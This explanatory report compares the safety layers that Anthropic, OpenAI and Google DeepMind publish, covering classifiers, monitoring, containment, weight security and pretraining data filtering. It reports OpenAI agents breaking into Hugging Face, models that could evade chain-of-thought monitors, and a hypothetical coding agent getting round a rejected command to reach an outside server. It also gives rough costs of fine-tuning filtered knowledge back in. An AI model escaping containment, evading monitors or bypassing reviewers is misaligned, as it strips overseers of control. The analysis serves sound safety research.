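# The safety layers named by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared

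## What a safety layer is, and where the three labs publish theirs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the Claude, GPT and Gemini families of AI models. All three publish accounts of how they try to keep these models from contributing to severe harm, such as a biological attack, a large cyberattack or sabotage by a model that acts against its developer's instructions. They hold that no single safeguard is enough, so they use several at once. This approach is called defence in depth, because harm requires every safeguard to fail. A layer is one safeguard that acts at its own point, for example a training method, a filter on answers or a lock on the files that make up the model.

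Anthropic gives an early example on the page where it records changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company planned four layers against misuse, each meant to catch what the one before had missed. The first layer, access controls, would determine which safeguards apply to which users. The second would use classifiers, separate models that flag or block text, to score each request, and each answer while the main model was still writing it. In the third, slower classifiers would examine the answers in more depth, perhaps with a model that needs little compute scanning the text and passing suspicious cases to a stronger one. The fourth was a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse.

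These four layers are all meant to keep a user from getting a dangerous answer, and none of them protects the files on the company's servers from theft. Anthropic put its plans for protecting those files under a separate heading, with seventeen kinds of control, including decoy copies that reveal an intruder and a rule that several people must approve any access to the model's files. The definition of defence in depth therefore needs a qualification. Harm can occur only if every layer on its particular path fails, but some paths have far fewer layers than the full list suggests.

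### Where layers act

Most layers act in one of four places. In training, developers can remove dangerous material from the data, teach the model to decline dangerous requests (refusal training) and shape its behaviour more generally, including whether it stays within its authorised scope (alignment training). During use, classifiers screen text, and access rules determine who gets which capabilities. After use, offline monitoring checks conversations and actions, and incident response limits any damage and fixes the weakness that led to it. The fourth place is around the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where security controls stop outsiders and unauthorised staff from copying them. Containment belongs here too, because it also puts a barrier around the model. It limits what the model can reach, for example by running it in an isolated test environment without internet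 access.

OpenAI instead sorts its safeguards by the stage of a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, has separate headings for research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident response. This scheme shows when a safeguard is in force. Where a safeguard acts matters more for judging its strength, because that determines who can get around it and how.

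### Three threats

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model for a dangerous purpose. Misalignment is a model acting against the intentions or limits set by its developer or user, without a malicious person asking it to. In a theft of weights, someone copies the model and can then run it without the developer's safeguards.

A classifier that blocks almost every request for help with a biological weapon may be a lab's strongest layer against misuse through the public product. It doesn't protect against someone who steals the weights, because the thief can run them on other machines without the classifier. It also doesn't help if a model breaks out of its test environment during an ordinary programming task, because there is no request for a weapon to block. The table shows the general pattern.

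| Where the layer acts | Against misuse | Against misalignment | Against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Removes knowledge or teaches refusal | Shapes what the model tends to do | Travels with the stolen copy, but the thief can retrain it |
| At the moment of use | Blocks requests, answers and unvetted users | Helps only if it also checks the model's own actions | No effect on a stolen copy |
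| After use | Finds abusers and new jailbreaks | Finds unauthorised actions, sometimes too late | May reveal the intrusion, but cannot recall the copy |
| Around the weights | Little effect, except on insiders | Containment limits what the model can reach | Main protection |

The labs divide the threats slightly differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats theft of a model's weights as a second route to misuse. For chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer argue that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. It lists misaligned systems in high-stakes settings separately. Once models can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, its recommendations also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, because a company's internal tools are often less restricted than its public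 products.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, lists loss of control as a category alongside cyber offence, weapons and harmful manipulation, and covers security in a separate chapter. Google DeepMind defines separate danger levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies by the evaluation organisation METR. The comparison treats weight security and deployment safeguards as distinct elements. All twelve companies' policies included deployment safeguards, and eleven included weight security.

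In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), distinguishes misuse from misalignment by what each depends on. He writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully they trained the model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Holding a model back means not using it, so it is not a layer in the ordinary sense. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic did something close to this by moving the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January, partly to better protect its weights and partly to strengthen alignment. Progress on one would not have made up for a lack of progress on the other.

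A safety layer against misalignment also has to guard against the model itself, and a more capable model can be harder to monitor. OpenAI's governance framework describes three tiers of loss-of-control risk, most of which OpenAI still regards as exploratory. In the middle tier, a model can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. A monitoring layer that works well on one generation of models may therefore need new evidence that it works on the next.

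### The frameworks and their current versions

The labs describe their layers in several kinds of document. One is the framework, which sets out in advance which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fourth revision since a complete rewrite in February, and does not appear to have changed since. The newest version of the Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind listed at the end of July was 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

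OpenAI's equivalent, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is much older, dated 15 April 2025. It requires safeguards before release for models with a High level of dangerous capability, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No replacement appears to have come out by late November. OpenAI was still using the levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

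OpenAI's governance framework of 28 May 2026 did not replace its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote the governance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The labs' frameworks describe what they intend to do, but not every intention is a firm commitment. For each capability threshold, Anthropic has one column for its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, and another for what the whole industry should do. It states that it cannot commit to the industry column unilaterally, so the safeguards in that column are not promises by Anthropic. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 of OpenAI's framework clearly better than its predecessor but "totally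 inadequate", especially for misalignment. It objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so naming a safeguard commits the company to little. That concern is relevant to every list of layers. Version 2 is apparently still current, so the criticism still applies to OpenAI's framework.

### Roadmaps, reports and posts

Roadmaps and research plans cover layers that a lab has not yet built or wants to strengthen. Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it distinguishes from hard commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" that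 it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison between an automated system and bounties that ran from April to September. This is evidence that Anthropic has become better at testing one layer, though Anthropic assessed the result itself. The number of jailbreaks that neither method finds remains unknown.

System cards describe a single model at its release. Google DeepMind uses model cards for this and puts the full evaluation results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover all its public models and some internal ones. Anthropic requires these reports to document the safeguards in place, discuss how effective they are and analyse the risk that remains despite them. It also commits to following the practices it describes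 there or reporting where it departs from them. This makes Risk Reports better evidence of which layers are in operation than frameworks or roadmaps are.

Two documents from one lab can appear to contradict each other when they cover different questions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, with an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus filed a day later. In the system card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research. In the filing, it announced that it had met the threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one, and the filing is based on expected future models.

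Posts around a risky release or after an incident are less systematic but often more revealing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, accompanied the first model that the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. It treats resistance to cyber abuse separately from alignment and monitoring, following the division between misuse and misalignment. A framework can require isolated test environments, but only a test or a failure shows whether they can contain a model. In its November post, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that such environments alone cannot contain highly capable models, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

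The labs write all of these documents themselves and choose what to disclose. Some outside checks are beginning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### Load-bearing layers

A list of ten safeguards does not show which of them a lab's confidence depends on. One way to find out is to delete one layer from the lab's argument that a model is safe enough for some use, then check whether the conclusion still follows. A layer is load-bearing if the conclusion does not follow without it.

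The test needs an explicit argument, ideally a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has been introducing safety cases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to one, since its case on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Claims 5 and 6 are that if misalignment does exist, catastrophic harm is "likely" or "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, depending on the kind. Removing the monitoring of Anthropic's internal use from the argument should weaken claims 5 and 6, but not claim 1, which is about what the models are able to do. Whether the overall conclusion still holds depends on how much risk the other claims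 exclude without monitoring.

Some of the safety in such an argument may come from the models' limited capabilities rather than from any layer. Anthropic accepts that an early case against sabotage by AI systems may "rely heavily on capability limitations". If those limitations are enough by themselves, the case does not depend on any layer, and it weakens as the models improve.

The test has to cover combinations of layers as well as single ones, because if either of two layers would be enough, the conclusion holds when one is removed but fails when both are. The test also checks only the lab's reasoning, not how well the layers work in practice. A layer can be essential to the argument and still turn out to be weak, or it can stop many attacks that the argument never mentions. OpenAI's governance framework provides for a written justification whenever the company accepts a systemic risk.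 The justification includes foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold, and the failure of a layer it depends on would be one of them.

### Lists, order and importance

The plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 lists its layers roughly in the order in which a request reaches them, so access controls come first because they act first. The headings of OpenAI's November post follow a model from research to release, and neither order is a ranking by importance.

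A claim that a layer is important is a separate statement, and it usually applies to a particular setting. For example, IT之家 reports that OpenAI says it relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring once employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack and code repositories. This gives some idea of the layers' relative importance during internal use, but not after public release. It also doesn't establish that OpenAI's safety argument depends on any of these layers, because a lab can rely more on a layer and still have an argument that would hold without it.

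A measure's absence from a list is even weaker evidence, because a lab may well use measures it does not name. In 2024, Anthropic described its security controls only in general terms to avoid helping attackers, and its public Risk Reports may omit material for legal, commercial or safety reasons.

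## How the three lists compare in names, order and commitment

Each lab has published several lists of layers, for different threats and at different times. The same layer often changes name and position from one list to the next, so the lists are easier to compare one threat at a time.

### Lists against misuse

Anthropic has three lists against misuse, written mainly with chemical and biological weapons in mind:

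- In its plan of October 2024, Anthropic named access controls, real-time classifiers, asynchronous monitoring (another term for offline monitoring), and jailbreak detection with rapid response.
- Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the ASL-3 protections against misuse, has six headings: real-time classifier guards, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty programme, threat intelligence and rapid response.
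- In the current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic names classifier guards, access controls for trusted users, and then red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. It ends with "a number of noteworthy security controls".

Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. For threat intelligence, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

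Of the six entries in the 2025 list, only the classifiers can block an answer while the user is waiting for it. Access controls determine which customers are exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic learns of jailbreaks through offline monitoring, the bug bounty and threat intelligence, and uses rapid response to close them.

OpenAI's shortest list is in *Path to Astra*. There OpenAI layers refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with threat disruption. It wrote that list for cyber abuse. The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons as well, and in it OpenAI starts from claims that it might make about malicious users, with individual safeguards underneath as possible support:

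- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: automated and human review stops abusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who get the model will not use it in a way that risks severe harm.

In Anthropic's 2024 plan, each layer was meant to catch what the previous one had missed. OpenAI's framework instead requires "one or more" of the claims to address each plausible route to severe harm. A single well-supported claim could be enough, for instance if only trusted customers could use the model. For Astra, OpenAI used several layers together, which is more than this part of the framework requires.

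Google DeepMind's list is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It divides mitigations into security mitigations, which protect the weights, and deployment mitigations, which counter dangerous use or behaviour of a deployed model. Its examples of deployment mitigations against misuse are safety post-training, monitoring, moderating accounts, finding and patching jailbreaks, verifying users and paying bug bounties. Post-training is the stage after a model's main training, when developers shape how it responds.

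### Lists against misalignment and theft

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI has two layers specifically for misalignment: model alignment, then monitoring and control. Its Preparedness Framework instead has five possible claims: lack of autonomous capability, value alignment, instruction alignment, reliable and robust system oversight, and system architecture. Lack of autonomous capability is not a safeguard, and OpenAI enters "not applicable" for it in the safeguards column. System architecture is what other documents call containment, and includes limits on a model's internet access, credentials and file access.

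Containment has since become more prominent. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI organises its protections around four layers and now includes sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alongside alignment and monitoring.

Google's examples of measures against misalignment are limiting affordances (what a model can reach and do), monitoring and escalation, auditing, and alignment training. Google adds its measures against large-scale misuse to this list.

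Anthropic has no comparable list. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, it plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. This is a plan to report on safety layers, and monitoring is the only one it names. Anthropic has more specific plans for the point when AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up. By then, it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to carry out systematic alignment assessments. It includes code review and restrictions on what models can do inside the company only in the column of recommendations for the whole industry.

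OpenAI's framework has the longest list of measures against theft, with headings that include access management, secure development and operational security. Google recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability and gives examples of measures, such as background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams. Anthropic's current framework doesn't itemise its existing security controls, although the October 2024 plan does.

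Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's programme into four areas: Security, Safeguards, Alignment and Policy. The first three correspond roughly to theft, misuse and misalignment. Policy consists of proposals to governments, so it isn't a layer in the sense used here.

### One layer, several names

Some of the differences between the lists are only in vocabulary. Anthropic's harmlessness training is much the same as OpenAI's post-trained refusals and Google's safety post-training. The same term can also refer to different layers. Anthropic uses "access control" both for exempting vetted customers from classifiers and for restricting which employees can touch the weights. OpenAI uses "monitoring" both for watching users and for watching the model. In Anthropic's Roadmap, "safeguards" covers only protections against dangerous use, while OpenAI's framework also has safeguards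 against a misaligned model.

The table sorts the entries by what they do. "Framework" means the lab names the layer in Anthropic's plan for itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, in either of OpenAI's two frameworks, or in Google's framework. "Other document" means the lab names the layer only in another of its documents discussed here. "Not found" means none of these documents names it.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
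|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Other document, for fine-tuning data only | Framework | Not found |
| Refusal and alignment training | Other document | Framework | Framework |
| Classifiers | Framework | Framework | Not found |
| Monitoring | Framework for AI development; other document for users | Framework | Framework |
| Access controls | Framework | Framework | Framework |
| Weight security and containment | Framework for weights; containment only as a recommendation to the industry | Framework | Framework |
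| Incident response | Other document | Framework | Framework |

OpenAI's column is complete more because of the kind of document OpenAI wrote than because of how well it protects its models. The Preparedness Framework has a long appendix of techniques that OpenAI could use, including some that it says need further research. Anthropic's entries are shorter because they summarise plans that it sets out elsewhere.

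### Why some layers are missing

Anthropic's six headings omit refusal training, the layer that users notice most, because they cover only what ASL-3 adds. Anthropic already trained its models to refuse under ASL-2, its previous and less demanding set of safeguards. The ASL-2 safeguards, reprinted in an appendix to the Anthropic report, also include usage policies, automated detection and protections for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular purpose). Anthropic counts harmlessness training together with the classifiers when it explains how it achieves defence in depth. A bug bounty for universal jailbreaks appears in both the ASL-2 baseline and the ASL-3 additions, so the division between them isn't exact.

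The baseline also accounts for Anthropic's only entry on data filtering. Anthropic filters the data in its fine-tuning products for harmful material, which stops customers from training the safeguards away but does not remove dangerous knowledge the model learned earlier. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, mentions filtering training data to remove such knowledge.

Google's examples include neither classifiers nor data filtering. Its entries for monitoring and jailbreak detection may well involve classifiers, since both would be hard to do on a large service without some kind of automated detector. Google does mention reviewing training data for signs of tampering, but as a security measure against attackers who want to corrupt the model. The framework also refers readers to a separate technical paper for both the misuse and the misalignment examples, so a "not found" in Google DeepMind's column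 is weak evidence that the lab has published nothing about a layer, let alone that it doesn't use one.

A list can also omit a layer that the same document describes a few paragraphs later. The three-layer misuse stack in *Path to Astra* leaves out restricted access, yet OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. The misalignment pair also omits isolation and network controls, although OpenAI describes strengthening both in its training systems.

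All three labs have reasons to avoid a fixed list. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined its safety levels by specific required controls. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future capabilities and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. Google may wait until a model reaches the relevant capability level before choosing particular mitigations. OpenAI calls its examples illustrative and warns against reading them as a definitive checklist. This flexibility is reasonable because nobody knows which techniques will work best on future models, but it also means an outsider cannot use the frameworks to check whether a lab has installed a particular layer.

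### How firm the commitments are

Anthropic words its commitment to existing deployment safeguards more firmly than the other two companies do. It called its October 2024 plan non-binding, but its current policy commits it to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and keeping "equally or more robust measures over time". The policy also requires its classifiers to be at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, the system it developed to screen requests and answers.

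The floor has two weaknesses. First, the policy doesn't specify which version of the classifiers sets it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifiers in its products were smaller than those that outside testers had attacked at scale, and that they might be less robust. (On one set of known attacks, the version it was about to release blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for its predecessor.) Second, the promise doesn't cover results. In its Roadmap, Anthropic says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The promise also applies to the package as a whole and allows the details to change, so Anthropic could drop its bug bounty, for example, and still keep its word if the remaining measures were at least as robust.

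Roadmap entries bind the company less. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired its only alignment goal, which was about upholding the constitution that it trains Claude to follow. It had tried an extra check on a sample of its training data, but the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic still plans to keep the public constitution up to date and to publish more of its thinking on alignment goals. For now, Alignment has no dated target, unlike the Roadmap's other three areas, Security, Safeguards and Policy.

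Google commits mainly to a procedure. Its safeguards "may include measures such as" the examples, so Google could leave one out without breaking the framework. It commits more definitely to developing safeguards, testing them and assessing the remaining risk once a model reaches one of the listed levels of dangerous capability. It will release the model externally only after an internal governance body finds that risk acceptable. Google has two kinds of capability level, and the assessment for the higher kind must include a safety case. The security condition is looser, because Google can either reach the recommended level or decide that the existing level is adequate for other reasons.

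OpenAI's framework makes stronger commitments on security than on deployment. Before deployment, a model with High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk", but the framework leaves the choice of safeguards open. For security, OpenAI writes "We will require" and names the practices. Some are specific enough for an auditor to check, such as multi-factor authentication and security staff on call around the clock. AI Lab Watch's objection that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance therefore applies most strongly to the deployment layers. OpenAI's governance framework is even vaguer about those layers. It commits OpenAI to using "appropriate safety mitigations" without listing them, although it does describe an incident response plan and several security controls.

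The labs also differ in how they would respond to a less careful competitor. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever other companies do. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, and it would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and remain more protective than the other developer. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models in its risk assessment, without equivalent conditions. A less careful competitor could therefore lower the standard for a Google or OpenAI model, though OpenAI's conditions limit how far.

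OpenAI's frameworks name all seven layers but leave the company free to choose among the deployment safeguards. Anthropic names fewer of them in its plan and promises not to weaken the protections against chemical and biological misuse. At each company, executives or an internal body decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Whether the order means anything

Access controls came first in Anthropic's 2024 plan and third in its 2025 report. In the 2025 report, access controls are exemptions from the classifiers, so it makes sense to explain the classifiers first, and the change in order does not mean that Anthropic had come to value access controls less. The 2024 plan follows the path of a request only loosely, because Anthropic planned to retrain the real-time classifiers on findings from offline monitoring and incident response.

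Anthropic does not list its broad areas in a fixed order. The Roadmap puts Safeguards before Alignment, but the Responsible Scaling Policy reverses the two when it introduces the same Roadmap.

OpenAI lists its misuse layers from the inside of the model outwards, ending with what happens after the conversation. The order is only partly chronological, because some of the classifiers read the model's internal activations and so work while the model is still producing its answer.

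The misalignment pair is the only case where a lab ranks the layers it lists. OpenAI describes detection and containment of misaligned actions as "a second layer of defense" and writes that these safeguards cannot replace good alignment. Its goal is for future models never to trigger them. Two weeks earlier, however, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had put monitoring before alignment in its list of "monitoring, alignment, and containment".

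The rank also describes OpenAI's aim more than its practice at every stage. In November, OpenAI wrote that it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, than after release, so one fixed order wouldn't fit both stages. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

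Google's misalignment examples begin with limiting affordances and end with alignment training, almost the reverse of OpenAI's pair. The framework introduces the list only as measures that its safeguards may include and gives the order no meaning, so the order doesn't show that Google DeepMind trusts containment more than training.

### A dangerous biology request

Suppose that someone with a basic science education wants a model's help to produce a dangerous virus.

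Anthropic trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers check both the request and the answer. Someone seeking harmful help needs a universal jailbreak to get past these layers reliably. If one works, the remaining layers are meant to find and block it before the person gets enough help. Anthropic assumes that the person would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. In that time, offline monitoring may detect the jailbreak or a bounty hunter may report it, and Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. In 2025 it forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on no more than about 10 to 20% of days.

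This reasoning fails if a single good answer is all the person needs, because the later layers would act too late. Anthropic acknowledges that it offers less protection against threats that need only a little guidance. If the person steals the login key of a customer who is exempt from the classifiers, the main obstacles are instead the security rules for trusted customers, monitoring of how they use the model and the search for leaked keys.

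Under its framework, OpenAI can filter dangerous details out of the training data so that the model may never learn them, which is an earlier barrier than any on Anthropic's list. Next, the model can be trained to refuse, and auxiliary models can block the request or the answer and pass difficult cases to a human. OpenAI can then ban the user and bring in law enforcement, and identity checks make it harder for the same person to return under a new name. These are all safeguards that OpenAI could use, and the ones that protect a given model are listed in its system card.

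Google's list includes user verification, which may keep a malicious user out, and safety post-training, which should make the model refuse. If the model answers anyway, it is unclear from the list whether monitoring, jailbreak detection and account moderation would interrupt the answer or act only after the user has read it. That difference is decisive for a threat that needs only one answer.

### An unauthorised agent action

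Suppose a coding agent is doing an ordinary job for a legitimate user. An automatic reviewer rejects one of its commands, and the agent looks for another way to reach a server outside its task. Nobody has asked for anything dangerous, so most of the misuse layers have nothing to detect.

OpenAI relies first on alignment training, which should make the agent accept the rejection. In the company's own tests of this situation, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. If it did, a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions should stop it. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before the agent continues, whereas a task running through the API, the interface for developers, stops. The ChatGPT user may therefore become the final safeguard, but may not understand what the agent was attempting. During training, the agent would be in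 a sandbox without live internet access and would have to break out before it could reach the server.

Under Google's measures, the agent may lack permission to reach the server. If it has permission, monitoring and escalation should alert someone to the attempt, and auditing may find it afterwards. These measures apply only once a model has reached a relevant capability level. A model reaches the lowest level when Google can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Within Google, the measures also apply only to high-risk uses. OpenAI's internal coverage is broader because it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

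Anthropic's published lists largely do not cover the agent. The six ASL-3 headings concern weapons, and on misalignment the company plans to describe its monitoring without specifying what should stop an action. Anthropic considers its current alignment assessments and monitoring sufficient to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low. Its closest dated goal is "eyes on everything", due by 1 January 2027. Under that goal, the company would record the attempt if the agent were working on Anthropic's own critical AI development, but the goal does not cover an agent working for a customer.

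## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. If developers remove the documents on a dangerous subject from that collection, the model may never learn the subject. A user who jailbreaks the model can then get much less dangerous information from it, and a thief who runs it without its classifiers also gains less.

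### How filtering works

Developers first use a classifier to score each document for how likely it is to contain dangerous information. They remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold and train a model from scratch on the rest. Then they test the model's dangerous and ordinary knowledge, ideally comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. A lower threshold removes more dangerous material, but also more harmless science.

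Unlearning has the same aim, but it tries to erase knowledge from a model that is already trained. Ordinary quality filtering removes spam, duplicates and garbled text to make the model more capable, so it would leave in a well-written paper on a deadly virus. The paper would also pass the tampering review that Google lists under security, because that review looks for material an attacker has planted.

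### What the labs have published

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an experiment that tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines missed documents and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that scored 0.94.

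They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. Tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge showed no significant drop at the threshold they chose. The result is encouraging but small, and because the unfiltered model was not much better than guessing, the experiment provides little evidence about a model that knows the subject well.

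When they added the larger classifier as a second step, the model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling, even though that classifier had done best on the artificial documents. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A lab therefore can't judge a filter by the classifier's accuracy alone, and has to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

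OpenAI has filtered the training data of at least two generations of models. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it reported using safety classifiers to remove data that could contribute to harm, including material on these four kinds of weapon. It called this an additional layer and wrote that most of its effective measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI reused the weapons filters for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

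Halving the biology data seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, the models did about equally well on biology. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because half of the documents may be enough to teach a subject, and the two models may have differed in other ways. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss did not depend on the filter either. OpenAI relied more on tests in which it deliberately fine-tuned the model for dangerous biology and still found it generally weaker than o3, a model it rated below its High level.

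Google's clearest statement about filtering concerns Gemma 3, an open-weight relative of Gemini. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. The underlying policies cover hate speech, personal information and instructions for harmful activities, so the filter was not aimed specifically at weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what frontier developers had said about filtering and found no precise details of what any of them had removed, how much they had removed, or how well the removal had worked.

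### Evidence from outside the labs

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, ran a much more thorough test. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and filtered out knowledge that is a proxy for the ability to make biological weapons.

The researchers' filter has two stages, to save computing power. A simple search for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", passes any document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers left out the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

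The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model can often guess from the way the options are written. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents to suppress medical knowledge. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. The effect was stronger in larger models, but 1.8 billion parameters is still far below the size of a frontier model.

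### Does it survive theft or open release?

A gap in the model's knowledge, unlike a classifier, stays with every copy of the weights. Whoever holds a copy can try to fill the gap by fine-tuning the model on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by later training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid the protection from later training.

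Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a lot for a safeguard to withstand, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could run that many for about $50 in computing time. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the harder part, since the dataset they used is part of a collection of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

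Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that predict the properties of proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and as with medicine, this had more effect on the larger models. But most of the relevant protein sequences are public, and fine-tuning on the missing ones restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown this yet.

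The protection filtering gives after a theft therefore depends on the thief. A group that can steal a frontier model's weights can probably pay for the computing and find people who know the subject, so filtering would delay it only briefly. Filtering would do more to stop a novice who gets a leaked copy. Even that protection may not last once the weights are public, because one skilled person can restore the knowledge and share the result. Wallace and colleagues point out that people already share versions of open models that no longer refuse requests.

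Newer research tries to make it harder to teach a model the filtered material later. *DETER* (2026), for example, proposes using the excluded documents during pretraining to make the model resistant to learning the subject, with ordinary filtering as the baseline to improve on.

### Knowledge supplied at run time

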